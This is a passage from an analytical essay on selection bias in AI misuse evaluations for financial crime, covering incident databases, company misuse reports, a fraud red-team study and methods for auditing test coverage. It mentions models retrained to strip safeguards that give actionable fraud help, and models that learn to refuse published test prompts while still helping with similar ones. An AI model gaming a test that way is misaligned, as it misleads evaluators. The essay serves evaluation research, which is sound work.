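The reply is also speculative. A model's advice may be too hard for a beginner to follow, and a chatbot conversation can leave a log that investigators may obtain, so AI could make some offenders easier to catch. The defence is a good reason to give simple schemes more weight than their share of offences, but evaluators still need to include well-hidden schemes to find out whether a model can help an unskilled offender avoid being caught.

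### When the bias is harmless

The error in the average depends on how detection and assistance vary together. Let d be the detection probability of an offence and a the model's assistance rate for that kind of offence. Then, taking averages over all offences,

measured rate − true rate = covariance of d and a ÷ average of d

The covariance is negative if the model helps more with schemes that are harder to detect. For Model X, it is −0.0175, and dividing it by the average detection probability of 0.175 gives the error of −10 percentage points.

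The error is zero whenever detection and assistance are unrelated. This is the case, for example, if every kind of scheme is equally likely to be detected, however low that probability is. Bourazas and colleagues proved a similar result for tax fraud. If auditors miss every kind of fraud at the same rate, the estimated probabilities change but the ranking of the firms does not. The error is also zero if the model helps equally often with every kind of scheme. It is small if the model refuses almost everything, including the schemes missing from the record.

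Other uses of an evaluation can still work when the average is somewhat biased. The ranking of two models is correct if one is better on every scheme type. A comparison over time gives the right percentage change if the test items stay the same and the new version reduces help with every type by the same proportion. A search for the worst case works if the test includes enough items of every type.

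An evaluator can avoid much of the bias by reporting results separately for each scheme type. If the caught and uncaught schemes of each type are alike, Model X's rates of 2 percent on simple schemes and 30 percent on well-hidden ones are unbiased, and selection distorts the result only when the evaluator averages them. With just 50 well-hidden cases, however, the 30 percent rate has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points either way.

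## Do other sources of misuse cases fill the gaps?

Enforcement records contain too few well-hidden, foreign and recent schemes, so an evaluator may want to add cases from elsewhere. But a second source can make the bias worse if it misses the same offences. In the example of Models X and Y, half of the offences were well hidden, but the record held 300 simple frauds and 50 well-hidden ones, a well-hidden share of 14 percent. If the evaluator adds 220 cases from victims' complaints, 200 of them simple and 20 well hidden, that share falls to 12 percent. Adding 60 cases from a leak instead, 50 of them well hidden, would raise it to 24 percent.

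### AI incident databases

AI incident databases collect published reports of harm in which an AI system played a part. Volunteers submit articles to the AI Incident Database, and editors review them. The AIAAIC Repository works in much the same way. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor uses software to gather incidents from the news.

These databases have two advantages over court records. Every entry concerns AI, whereas most judgments published now describe schemes planned before ChatGPT existed. An entry also needs only a press report, so it can appear within days and without a defendant. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025), an analysis of the AI Incident Database, includes a case in which scammers posing as Brad Pitt reportedly used AI-generated pictures to deceive a French interior decorator for 18 months, and she sent them $850,000. The database could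 include the case without waiting for anyone to identify the scammers.

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes a funnel of six stages that a harm must pass through to reach such a database. The table applies the funnel to the invented purchasing manager who took bribes from a supplier, assuming the manager had asked a chatbot for help hiding them.

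| Stage | What has to happen | How the manager's case could drop out |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | The harm occurs and someone could detect it | Nobody notices the bribes |
| Attribution | Someone recognises that AI played a part | Investigators find the bribes but not the chatbot conversation |
| Recording | Someone makes a record, and it survives | The employer deletes the manager's files |
| Disclosure and reporting | The record reaches someone who reports it | The employer keeps its investigation confidential |
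| Capture | The database picks up the report | Only a local Chinese newspaper covers the case |
| Within scope | The report fits the database's definition | The article discusses AI and bribery in general, not one incident |

The attribution stage probably removes most of the financial crimes that a misuse evaluation is about. The victim of a deepfake may eventually realise that the face or voice was false, but if a chatbot helps someone disguise a bribe, nothing about the bribe shows that AI was involved. As with court records, an offence can enter the databases only if someone notices it, but someone must also link it to AI. For well-hidden schemes, the databases are therefore likely to be even less complete than enforcement records.

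*A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) found 499 incidents involving generative AI in two AI incident databases and classed 198 as malicious use, much of it involving deepfakes. Malicious use was the most common cause of harm from AI-generated images, audio and video, but for text it was the model making things up. Li and colleagues warn that sensational and familiar harms such as deepfakes may be over-reported, while people who use AI where it isn't allowed may hide it. Financial cases of any kind are scarce. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) counted 905 entries in the AIAAIC database in May 2024, of which 40 concerned banking or financial services.

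The geographical gaps partly overlap with those in American enforcement records. Of the 905 entries, 424 (46.9 percent) concerned the United States alone, compared with 59 for the United Kingdom, 53 for China and 21 for India. Some of that imbalance may be real, because American companies make many of the systems. But Richards and colleagues report that the AI Incident Database takes its reports almost exclusively from English-language media, and that it includes only a very small fraction of the incidents in the media. An evaluator who combined it with SEC cases would gain some foreign scams, but mostly ones covered in English.

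What a few people read also influences which incidents get into the AI Incident Database. As of May 2024, four named contributors had submitted about half of its 657 incidents. Mengesha and colleagues report that by 2026 it had 1,460 incidents and 123 named contributors, but that most contributors just submit articles they happen to come across.

Automatic collection reduces the reliance on volunteers but can record the same incident more than once. The OECD monitor groups articles that appear within four days of each other, so a story that returns to the news a month later can count as a new incident. Mengesha and colleagues searched American entries from 2025 for cases in which chatbots had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found 77 matches, but only three individual cases remained after they removed duplicates and general articles. A random sample from such a database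 would mostly represent the stories journalists kept writing about.

Mengesha and colleagues developed a method for judging whether a harm is growing faster than AI use, but it works poorly for deliberate misuse because "attackers declare nothing, and failed attacks go unreported". They could not classify the trend in either cyberattacks or deepfake scams. The databases are more useful for noticing new types of scheme than for deciding how many test items each type should get.

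### What AI companies publish about misuse

AI companies can see an offender's conversation with the model as it happens. They can act without a victim or a prosecutor, and they can ban an account before the user does any harm. In principle, an evaluator with access to those conversations could write test items in offenders' own words and avoid the hindsight wording of court judgments.

The public reports contain much less than that, though they are recent. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, published in September 2026, covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It has seven areas: hacking, influence campaigns, surveillance, scams and fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons, and "distillation" (training a rival model on Claude's answers). The cases range from Russian espionage to a network of fake dating apps. Insider trading, bribery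 and money laundering have no area of their own.

In July, OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) described a group based in Cambodia that used ChatGPT for investment, romance and gambling scams and to impersonate law enforcement. Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026) covers the company's October report on Russian and Iranian influence campaigns, including a fake research centre in Latin America. The Google Threat Intelligence Group's *From Prompting to Autonomy* covers the misuse of Google's Gemini and of other companies' tools.

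AI companies' misuse reports cover some of the cases that courts miss because the offenders are abroad. American prosecutors struggle to reach scam groups in South-East Asia, but OpenAI can close their accounts and describe what the groups were doing. The reports also come out within months, whereas a contested judgment takes at least five years.

The cases that AI companies publish still depend on how each company detects misuse. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page lists four ways the company finds cases: detection tools, its enforcement team, intelligence partners and open sources. OpenAI began its Cambodian investigation after a lead from WhatsApp. Leads of this kind suit scams, because scammers contact large numbers of strangers. An executive planning to trade on a secret contacts nobody, and may ask the model only one or two questions. Because these look like ordinary questions about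 securities law, the model answers them and detection software could easily miss them.

Companies then select again when they decide which cases to analyse and publish. In a June 2026 analysis, Anthropic examined 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity over the previous year. These were a subset of the accounts banned in that period, chosen because there was enough detail to assess the attackers' techniques. Users who did little before the ban or left few clues were presumably more likely to be left out. Companies write case studies about far fewer cases. OpenAI reported on just over 40 networks between February 2024 and October 2025, or about two a month (*Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, 2025). Anthropic says the cases in its September report "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel it has found. A test built from them would be better for finding the worst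 case than for estimating the average.

Past cases also affect future detection. Anthropic used its analysis of the 832 accounts to update the classifiers that look for high-risk users. The updated classifiers should catch more people who behave like those already banned. This could create the same feedback loop as in predictive policing, though leads from outside the company would weaken that loop.

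Counts of bans are therefore hard to interpret. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) built an index of AI incidents from Anthropic's bans, disclosures from OpenAI, lawsuits, and the AI Incident Database, which they call a "known floor" on the true number. They estimated that incidents per unit of AI use fell by more than 80 percent between 2023 and 2025. The ratio still fell when they removed any one source, but it rose sharply when they removed both the database and the lawsuits, leaving only company disclosures. They reasonably attribute this rise partly to missing data for 2023, but a company can also ban more accounts because it has hired more investigators.

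### Misuse outside the companies' view

The companies' reports omit most misuse of open-weight models, because people can run them on their own computers, where the developer never sees the conversation. In the incidents that Li and colleagues studied, every identifiable tool for making fake nude images used an open-source model. If a company gets better at catching criminals, some will switch to open models, and the company's next report may describe less misuse even if the total has not changed.

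Google is a partial exception because it also investigates attacks on other organisations. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) draws on Gemini and on the work of Google's Mandiant, which organisations hire after a security breach. Mandiant's investigations can reveal the use of other companies' models and of open models, but only after a victim has noticed something wrong. An earlier Google report covered a criminal AI service that its sellers advertised as custom-built but that actually combined commercial and open-source tools, according to Security Affairs' *Google*.

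Even on commercial models, each company may see only a fragment of a scheme. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that threat activity seldom stays on one platform and does not always stay on one AI model. Someone who gets a cover letter from one model and a spreadsheet from another may look innocent to both companies. Schemes split up this way are probably under-represented in the reports, and FinSafetyBench's one-offence summaries break apart similar schemes.

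### The AI Security Institute's test

Experts can design scenarios without waiting for a published case. The most detailed example for fraud is a study by Mai and colleagues for the UK's AI Security Institute, which covers three frauds. In a romance scam, the offender poses as a possible partner on a dating site and persuades the victim to send money. In CEO impersonation, the offender pretends to be an executive to trick an employee into transferring funds. In identity theft, the offender uses someone's personal data to access accounts or other resources.

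Each scenario has a version for each of three offenders: a person with few technical skills, a person who knows about programming or cybersecurity, and an organised group. The researchers divided every fraud into six stages:

1. Planning and preparation
2. Gathering information about targets
3. Falsifying an identity, website or document
4. Contacting and deceiving the victim
5. Avoiding detection
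6. Scaling up to reach more victims

The model gets two prompts per stage, an opening request and a follow-up, so a full test has 12 prompts. The prompts stay the same whatever the model replies, which makes the models easier to compare but the conversation less realistic. Mai and colleagues wrote each prompt in two versions, one that stated a criminal purpose and one that sounded innocent. With three scenarios and three offenders, that makes 216 prompts. The models generally gave more help with the innocent-sounding version.

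The researchers ran 1,674 of these 12-prompt tests on 14 models with various settings, for a total of 20,088 evaluations. They repeated each one five times to allow for variation in the replies. GPT-4.1 graded every reply on two six-point scales. The first measured actionability, or whether the offender could use the material directly. A grade of 1 is a refusal, 2 is generic information, 3 is a draft that needs more work and 4 is material ready to use. The top two grades are for software tools that carry out tasks. The second scale measured whether the reply brought together more information than a web search would. The researchers did not run the searches, so this grade depends on experts' judgement of what a search would find.

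On actionability, 88.5 percent of replies scored two or below, and 5.6 percent scored four or above. On information, 67.5 percent scored two or below. Mai and colleagues conclude that text-generating models give limited practical help with these frauds. GPT-4.1's actionability grades agreed fairly well with those of human experts (0.72 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement), though the experts agreed more closely with one another (0.85).

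Two of the 14 models were "uncensored", meaning that someone had retrained an open-weight model to remove its safeguards. Of their replies, 22.5 percent scored four or above on actionability. The companies' misuse reports therefore miss conversations with some of the models that help offenders most.

In its summary of the study, the AI Security Institute says the high-scoring replies came "almost entirely" from open-weight models with weakened or removed safeguards. The paper's figures make this hard to accept. The two uncensored models produced only about one reply in 16, because the researchers tested many of the other models at several settings. Of the uncensored models' replies, 22.5 percent scored high for actionability, which accounts for roughly a quarter of all the high actionability scores. Most of the rest must have come from models that nobody had deliberately uncensored.

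The newest models in the study date from 2025, and developers have released much stronger ones since. In its September 2026 report, Anthropic concluded that sophisticated cyberattacks no longer require sophisticated attackers. This conclusion is a good reason not to assume the 88.5 percent figure holds for current models. It doesn't contradict Mai and colleagues, though, because Anthropic was describing hacking by AI agents and had picked out its most notable cases.

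### Do the expert scenarios inherit the same bias?

Mai and colleagues chose the three frauds for their prevalence and impact, and the figures they cite come from known cases. Romance fraud costs £106 million a year in Britain, identity fraud makes up 59 percent of reported cases, and CEO fraud causes average losses of more than £10,000. They also used the AI Incident Database to identify the features of real frauds. Police and policy officials then confirmed that the scenarios represented priority threats and checked the prompts for realism.

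This process avoids the later filters that shape court records. Police hear about many frauds that prosecutors never take up, including some by offenders abroad, and experts can describe them without waiting for a judgment. But the scenarios still depend on someone noticing and reporting the fraud, because both the crime figures and the officers' experience come from reported cases. Officers can judge whether a prompt resembles cases that have reached the police, but they have much less basis for judging a scheme that never does, and they may reject an unfamiliar scenario as unrealistic. The victims of all three chosen frauds are likely to find out eventually.

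Mai and colleagues also left out two of the three ways to commit fraud under the UK's Fraud Act 2006. They tested fraud by false representation, but not fraud by failing to disclose information or by abusing a position of trust, on the grounds that these two "centre on human interactions and are unlikely to benefit from AI". This is an odd reason, since a romance scam also centres on human interaction. Because those offences were left out, we can't tell from the study whether the assumption is right. Employees who quietly misuse their position, like the invented purchasing manager, are among the offenders victims are least likely to notice.

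The choice of scenarios affects the result because the models responded differently to the three frauds. When the prompts stated a criminal purpose, the average actionability score was 1.62 for CEO impersonation, 1.46 for romance scams and 1.17 for identity theft. The offender's level of skill, by contrast, made little difference. The 88.5 percent figure is an average over the three frauds, so including a fourth could have raised or lowered it. Mai and colleagues acknowledge this, citing document forgery as a common fraud that might produce different results.

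Their choice is easy to defend on practical grounds, because each scenario required workshops with experts and it makes sense for a government institute to start with frauds that harm many people. The test also includes a stage on avoiding detection, which court files describe mainly for people who failed at it. So even when the expert method takes its types of fraud from the record, it can cover details within a type that the record leaves out.

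Experts could probably fill more of the gap if evaluators consulted different experts and asked them different questions. A forensic accountant or a bank's compliance officer may know of schemes that an employer dealt with privately. Asking experts "What would you expect to miss?" is also likely to produce different scenarios from asking "Is this realistic?"

### Leaks, tips, complaints and interviews

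Leaked documents can contain schemes that every official detection method has missed, such as the offshore tax evasion that random audits rarely found. Leaks don't depend on a regulator's priorities or a victim's complaint. But a leak may cover only one firm's clients, and evaluators can't obtain a second leak at will to balance the sample. Many of the arrangements in the files may also be legal, so evaluators would need a lawyer to identify the offences.

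Whistleblowers' tips come from insiders who know how a scheme works. But tips, like court cases, tend to leave out schemes that one person runs alone, and the SEC's rewards steer whistleblowers towards misconduct it already pursues. Tips are also confidential, so evaluators normally can't read them. An agency could write anonymous scenarios from the tips, as long as it changed enough details to protect the whistleblowers.

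Complaints from victims arrive quickly and in large numbers, and they cover offenders who will never be brought to court. The complaints the FBI receives about fake cryptocurrency investments probably give a better picture of that fraud than the few resulting prosecutions. Like victim surveys, though, complaints add almost nothing on insider trading or bribery. Victims can also repeat only what the scammer said, not what the scammer planned or found difficult, so test writers have to guess where a chatbot would have helped.

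Interviews with offenders are the best source for writing realistic requests, because offenders can say what they didn't know at the start, whom they asked for help and what they would ask a chatbot today. But offenders are easiest to find in prison, which brings back the courts' selection. Researchers have recruited burglars through street contacts, but that seems unlikely to work for fraudulent executives. Interviewers could partly correct for this selection by asking convicted offenders about undiscovered offences, including other people's. Offenders have good reasons to keep quiet about their own, and some will exaggerate, so an evaluator would want several independent accounts before using a scheme.

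### Should evaluators publish items about undetected schemes?

Publishing test items from court records carries little risk of teaching anyone a new crime, because the judgment is already public and the authorities know about the scheme. An item from a leak or an expert's private knowledge may describe something that still works, and publishing it could give the idea to people who had not thought of it. Test sets that fill more of the gaps in the record may therefore be more dangerous to publish.

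The prompt is often the least sensitive part of an item, since it can state a goal and leave the method to the model. The grading guide is more sensitive because it has to describe what a useful answer contains. A high-scoring reply may itself be a set of instructions. An evaluator who withheld the prompts but published the guide and the replies would therefore prevent little harm. Mai and colleagues share their prompts, detailed grading guides and code only with verified researchers on request. The paper also omits their detailed analysis of where AI could help at each stage.

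Restricting access also protects the test. Published items can end up in the data developers use to train their next models. A model may then learn to refuse those prompts while still helping with similar ones, so its score improves more than its behaviour does.

The main drawback is that outsiders can't check the work. They have to take the evaluator's word that an undetected scheme is real, that the prompt is fair and that the selection was sensible. Researchers outside well-known institutions may also find it harder to get access.

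Secrecy can help offenders too, because banks and regulators are unlikely to look for a scheme they have never heard of. The study of executives' suspicious but disclosed share sales gave investigators a reason to start looking. Researchers who find a flaw in software face the same conflict, and commonly tell the maker first and publish once it is fixed. Anthropic similarly shares intelligence about misuse with authorities and industry partners where appropriate, and publishes selected cases. An evaluator could tell the relevant regulator about an undetected scheme before testing models on it. But changing a law or a bank's controls may take years, so some items would have to stay restricted for a long time.

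A test set in two parts seems the best compromise. The evaluator would publish the items from court records in full and restrict the items about undetected schemes. For the restricted items, it would report only their number, the broad types they cover and how each model scored. If both parts were graded the same way, comparing the scores would give a first estimate of the difference between r and h, the rates at which a model helps with recorded and unrecorded schemes. Even a few dozen restricted items would narrow the possible range for h.

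## How can an evaluation's coverage be audited?

Adding cases from leaks, complaints or experts helps only if they fill gaps in the test, and an evaluator can't tell whether they do without listing the gaps. A coverage audit compares the test items with an independent list of what they should include. Coverage is the share of a threat model that the items represent, where a threat model is a description of who might misuse an AI model, for what purpose, by what means and against whom.

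The audit described here has seven steps. Researchers have applied several of them to AI benchmarks but seldom to misuse evaluations, and nobody seems to have applied all seven to an evaluation built from enforcement records.

| Step | Tried on AI evaluations? |
|---|---|
| 1. Write down the claim that the evaluation should support | Partly: benchmarks state a purpose, but usually a broad one |
| 2. List the offences without using the record | Yes, from statutes and regulations; full crime scripts are a proposal |
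| 3. Tag every test item | Yes for the type of risk; tagging by how the case was discovered is a proposal |
| 4. Count empty and thin cells | Yes |
| 5. Estimate how many scheme types are missing | Yes for failures of coding agents; a proposal for misuse |
| 6. Rebuild part of the test from a held-out source | A proposal, with some partial precedents |
| 7. Report the gaps | Partly |

### Start with the claim

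In a hypothetical evaluation, an evaluator draws 200 cases at random from one country's financial-crime judgments and writes one test item from each. The evaluator wants to report that "This model seldom helps people commit financial crime." This claim covers every offender, country and scheme, so almost any gap in the test cases would undermine it. The narrower claim "This model seldom helps with offences like those our courts punished between 2019 and 2024" is much easier to support, but interests few readers.

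A useful claim has an intermediate scope, such as "This model seldom helps employees commit or hide financial crime at the company they work for." An auditor can use it to decide which gaps matter. The test can leave out offshore tax evasion by wealthy individuals, which the claim doesn't cover, but it should include cases like a purchasing manager secretly taking bribes.

The evaluator should write the claim before anyone counts the items. Otherwise, they may be tempted to adjust the claim until the existing items cover it. Narrowing a claim after an audit is honest, but readers should see both versions.

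### A list that does not depend on who got caught

The auditor next needs a list of offences from outside the enforcement record. A criminal code is the obvious place to start.

LJ-Bench, for example, uses the Model Penal Code as a framework but takes most of its detail from California law. Tseng and colleagues took 41 of their 76 crime types from the chapter titles of that law. They took the other 35 from earlier benchmarks and checked that each was punishable under Californian or federal law. They then wrote 630 questions by hand and matched the crime types to laws in Canada and China and to United Nations rules.

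The list exposed large gaps in five earlier benchmarks. For 45 of the 76 types, none of the five had more than three questions, and for 16 types, including embezzlement, they had none. Money laundering had one question across all five.

For financial crime, however, the list is too coarse. It has one type called "fraud", which covers any criminal deception for financial or personal gain, and no separate type for insider trading. Its bribery types cover officials and witnesses, so there is no obvious place for a manager who takes bribes from a supplier. FinRedTeamBench divides financial misconduct into 34 sub-categories. An auditor of a financial evaluation would need to use securities, tax and company law as well as the criminal code.

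Tseng and colleagues also published a list of the chapters they left out, with reasons, and every auditor should do the same. They dropped some chapters as self-explanatory or too specific, including one on fraudulent documents of title to goods. They merged others into broader types, such as putting crimes against elderly and disabled people under hate crime, where an auditor would be unlikely to look for a scam aimed at pensioners.

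### Crime scripts

Statutes seldom describe how people carry out an offence. Criminologists do this by writing crime scripts, which break the offence into stages. Cornish's *The Procedural Analysis of Offending and Its Relevance for Situational Prevention* took the idea from cognitive science, where a script is the sequence of events that people expect in a familiar situation, such as entering a restaurant, ordering, eating, paying and leaving. A script also has roles, props and locations, and it can have several "tracks", such as fast food and fine dining. Cornish divides professional car theft into theft, concealment, disguise, marketing and disposal.

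A coarse script for the purchasing manager might have four stages, which are agreeing the bribe, receiving it, hiding it from colleagues and spending the money. If the court convicted the manager only of bribery, the judgment will mostly describe the agreement and the payment. An auditor who counts test items by stage would find hardly any for hiding the bribe or spending the money. Counting only by scheme type would not reveal this, because every item would be under "bribery".

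Mai and colleagues used a similar approach, dividing each of their three frauds into six stages, one of which was avoiding detection. Tseng and colleagues based their questions on preparation, place and timing, and how far the harm could spread, but none of these topics is specifically about concealment, the part of an offence that court records are most likely to describe badly.

Crime scripts can have the same bias as the records they are based on. Cornish points out that police may know a lot about how thieves disguise stolen cars, because that helps with detection, but less about other stages of the crime. For many crimes, only fragments of the process are known. A script written entirely from court files will therefore have the same gaps as the test. Cornish suggests combining offenders' own accounts with other sources.

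There is also little guidance on how to write a script. Dehghanniri and Borrion found no publication that describes the whole process. In a doctoral thesis that reviews the literature, Dehghanniri identifies potential problems with current methods. Two analysts could easily write different scripts for the same offence, so it makes sense to have them work separately and compare the results.

### Tagging the items

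The auditor then gives every test item five tags. The table shows them for an item based on the purchasing manager.

| Tag | Entry | Gap it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Scheme type | Bribery by a supplier | Offences that prosecutors rarely pursue |
| Offender's skill | Some expertise | Too few careful or well-advised offenders |
| Jurisdiction | China | Offenders beyond the authorities' reach |
| Year of conduct | 2021 | Recent schemes that have not reached court |
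| How the case came to light | A colleague's report | Schemes that this kind of detector misses |

The jurisdiction tag should record where the offender acted, because a registered address can be misleading, as it was for the foreign-run shell companies that gave addresses in Colorado. The year tag should record the year of the offence, which may be five or more years before the judgment.

The last tag is the most direct evidence of selection. If 150 of 200 cases began with an alert from market-surveillance software, the test probably contains few schemes that such software overlooks. Judgments often omit how a case began, so taggers need an "unknown" option, and the auditor should report how often they used it.

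Software can help with an audit by extracting descriptions of criminal conduct from court decisions. Bendová, Knap and colleagues (2025) did this with Slovak decisions in *What Are the Facts?*. Law students judged that extracts from a language model and from a carefully designed text search each matched human ones in about 90 percent of cases. A simple text search reached 34.5 percent. Judging how skilled an offender was is harder than finding the passage that describes the offence.

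For judgements like that, two people should tag the items independently. *Who is Responsible?* (2025) did this for whole benchmarks, with two reviewers using a written codebook to score each one from 0 (no coverage) to 2 (strong coverage) on ten criteria. The auditor should also correct the taggers' agreement for chance. Suppose two taggers each label 65 percent of items "low skill" and agree on 90 percent of items. If they had assigned labels at random in those proportions, they would still have agreed on 54.5 percent (0.65² + 0.35²). Their agreement beyond chance is then (0.90 − 0.545) ÷ (1 − 0.545), or 0.78, where 1 is perfect.

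*Who is Responsible?* also combines the ten scores into an index. The benchmark MLCommons AI Safety v0.5 got 7 of 20 possible points, or 0.35. Two benchmarks can both score 0.35 but have different gaps, so an audit should publish the separate counts.

### Empty and thin cells

With the tags in place, the auditor can count the items in each combination. The invented evaluation might look like this:

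| | Low skill | Some expertise | Professional help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insider trading | 48 | 14 | 0 |
| Bribery | 36 | 9 | 2 |
| Money laundering | 21 | 17 | 12 |
| Accounting fraud | 25 | 16 | 0 |

The table has two empty cells, both for offenders with professional help. Counting items by crime alone would not reveal these gaps, because each kind of crime has at least 41 items.

A cell can also have too few items to support a conclusion. If a model refuses all n items in a cell, its true assistance rate on such cases could still, with 95 percent confidence, be as high as

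1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a model refuses every item in a cell, the one-sided 95 percent upper bound on its compliance rate is 78 percent for the 2 bribery items with professional help, 28 percent for the 9 with some expertise, and 6 percent for the 48 low-skill insider-trading items. Ruling out a rate above 10 percent at that confidence level requires at least 29 items, all refused. Only two of the twelve cells have that many, while eight have fewer and two are empty.

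Looking at two tags at a time is more practical than using all five at once. Four kinds of crime, three skill levels, four jurisdictions, three periods and five ways of coming to light make 720 combinations, so 200 items must leave at least 520 of them empty. The auditor should also mark combinations that can't occur or that the claim doesn't cover, so that nobody wastes time filling them.

Researchers have counted cells like this for general AI safety. *Bench-2-CoP* (2025) sorted benchmark questions by 13 capabilities that matter under the EU's AI Act. Three had no questions: evading human oversight, self-replication or self-improvement, and AI research. Autonomy had five. Handling several kinds of media, such as text and images, had 9,502, or 81 percent of the questions about capabilities. According to *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026), the builders of the AIR 2024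 benchmark compared three alternatives with their own list of risks drawn from regulation. The best covered 71 percent of the categories at the list's third level of detail.

### How many scheme types are missing from the list?

Counting cells can find gaps only in a list that somebody has already written. Ecologists face a similar problem when they survey rainforest insects and want to know how many species they have missed. Their methods use the rare species in a sample to learn about the species nobody has seen yet. In *STADS*, Böhme (2018) applied these methods to software testing, where a program called a fuzzer feeds generated inputs into other software to find bugs, and treated each kind of program behaviour as a species.

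Suppose the auditor sorts the 200 cases more finely, into 40 scheme types. Twelve of these types appear once and six appear twice. The chance that the next case belongs to a new type is then roughly

types seen once ÷ number of cases = 12 ÷ 200 = 6 percent

This is the Good–Turing estimate. According to *Besting Good–Turing* (2025), I. J. Good published it in 1953, after working with Alan Turing on codebreaking at Bletchley Park. The reasoning behind it is to remove each case from the sample in turn and check whether its type appears among the other 199. In 12 of the 200 checks it doesn't, because the type occurred only once.

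The estimate is imprecise. *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (2025) describes it as unbiased but extremely variable. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) quotes a guarantee that the error is at most

1/N + 2.42 × √(ln(4/γ) ÷ N)

with probability at least 1 − γ, where N is the number of cases. For 200 cases and 95 percent confidence (γ = 0.05), that is 36 percentage points, so the guarantee is only that the chance lies somewhere between 0 and 42 percent. This bound has to hold for every possible mix of types, however awkward. A common approximation gives a more realistic range of about 1 to 11 percent.

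Subtracting 6 percent from 100 gives 94 percent, which *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) calls sample coverage. It means that about 94 percent of the cases in the archive belong to scheme types the auditor has seen. The auditor may have seen a smaller share of the types themselves, because there could be many unseen types if each is rare.

To estimate the number of types, ecologists often use a formula called Chao1:

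types seen + (types seen once)² ÷ (2 × types seen twice) = 40 + 12² ÷ (2 × 6) = 52

So there are probably at least 12 types the auditor has not seen. The formula is accurate if all types are about equally rare. If some are much rarer than others, the true number is higher, so 52 is best treated as a minimum. The simpler method in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, which divides the 40 types by the sample coverage of 0.94, gives only 43. That would be right if every type were equally common, which is unlikely for financial crime.

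The 12 missing types would not all turn up in the next batch of cases. If they share the 6 percent equally, each has a 0.5 percent chance of being the next case and a 63 percent chance of appearing at least once in another 200. Doubling the sample should therefore reveal seven or eight new types. *Rarity of Singletons Matters & Supplementary Materials* (2026) illustrates the difference between the next batch and the eventual total with a language model's fifteen answers to the same question. Formulas like Chao1 estimate the eventual total, so they overestimated how many new meanings a further batch of answers would contain.

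Both methods need cases drawn at random from the archive, before anyone removes duplicates or sets quotas. In FinRedTeamBench, no sub-category appears only once, so the Good–Turing estimate of what is missing would be zero, but only because the builders chose how many cases to put in each sub-category. FinSafetyBench's removal of near-duplicates would raise the estimate, since it could make a common scheme look rare.

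### What these estimates can't include

The methods work in software testing. Böhme ran a popular fuzzer on six open-source programs for a total of 8.2 months and found that the estimates had reasonably low bias and high precision, even though the fuzzer did not choose inputs purely at random. But the estimates covered only behaviour the fuzzer could reach.

The same limit applies to court records. The 6 percent is the chance that the next *published judgment* describes a new type of scheme. A type that the authorities never detect will not appear in the judgments, so it does not affect either estimate. An archive could contain every scheme type that courts ever see, have a Good–Turing estimate of zero, and still omit half of all scheme types.

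Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) provide the closest example for AI in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*. They studied when a developer has tested a system enough to release it. Their method maintains an upper limit on the chance of a new kind of failure, and the limit remains valid even if the developer checks it after every test and stops as soon as it is low enough. An auditor who keeps adding cases until the Good–Turing estimate is low enough would need a similar guarantee.

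Researchers tried one method for auditing coverage on 5,001 recorded sessions of AI coding agents, in which they had identified 538 kinds of failure. The method needed about 3,000 sessions on average to certify that the chance of a new kind of failure was below 10 percent. Most benchmarks built from court cases are smaller than that. The number of sessions needed depends heavily on how finely the researchers divided the failures, and a coarser list would have needed fewer.

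The method can also handle test cases that differ from real use, but only if the tester knows how much more or less often each kind of case occurs in the test than in real use. For enforcement records, the tester must know the relative detection probabilities, the same requirement that makes reweighting difficult. Li, Hays and colleagues add that their limit ignores severity, so a rare failure counts the same whether it is trivial or disastrous.

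### Overlap between two sources

An auditor can also use a second source to estimate what is missing, with a method called capture–recapture. Biologists use it to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They catch some, mark them, put them back and later catch another batch. If two thirds of the second batch have marks, the first catch was probably about two thirds of all the fish.

Suppose the court archive contains 40 scheme types, a group of forensic accountants lists 30, and 20 are on both lists. The archive has two thirds of the accountants' types. If it also has two thirds of all types, the total is

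40 × 30 ÷ 20 = 60

The two lists together contain 50 different types (40 + 30 − 20), so about 10 are on neither.

This works only if being on one list does not make a type more likely to be on the other. Suppose some of the accountants learned about fraud by reading court judgments, and the overlap is therefore 25. The estimate falls to 48, of which the lists already contain 45, so the auditor would be falsely reassured that only three types seem to be missing. The SEC's alert about fake advisers is an extreme case, because it summarised the SEC's own lawsuits.

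The estimate can be too low even if neither source has copied anything, because both tend to include the same conspicuous schemes. Suppose there are 40 conspicuous scheme types and 40 well-hidden ones. Each source independently includes 80 percent of the conspicuous types and 10 percent of the hidden ones. On average, each list has 36 types, and 26 are on both. The formula gives a total of about 50, when the true number is 80. The lists together contain 46 types, so the auditor would conclude that four are missing, when 34 are.

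The estimate can also be too high. If employers either report a fraud to the police or deal with it privately, court records and company files will share fewer types than they would by chance. For most pairs of sources on financial crime, the bigger problem is probably that both overrepresent conspicuous schemes.

Ormosi (2011), in *A tip of the iceberg?*, applied a more elaborate version of this method to cartels, groups of companies that illegally agree on prices or divide up markets. The data covered 492 firms that the European Commission had caught by 2005, 94 of them more than once. A firm caught in 1990 and again in 1994 must also have been catchable in the years between, so those years are evidence of how often the Commission misses such firms. The estimated chance of detection was below 20 percent in all but three years, and often below 10 percent.

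Ormosi recognised that captures may not be independent, because one raid can expose several cartels at once and firms may change their behaviour after being caught, much as some animals learn to avoid traps. The best model allowed for this. In the year after a capture, a firm had a 29 percent chance of remaining in the group that could be caught again, compared with 88 percent in other years. Some of the firms that left had presumably stopped colluding, while others may have become better at hiding it.

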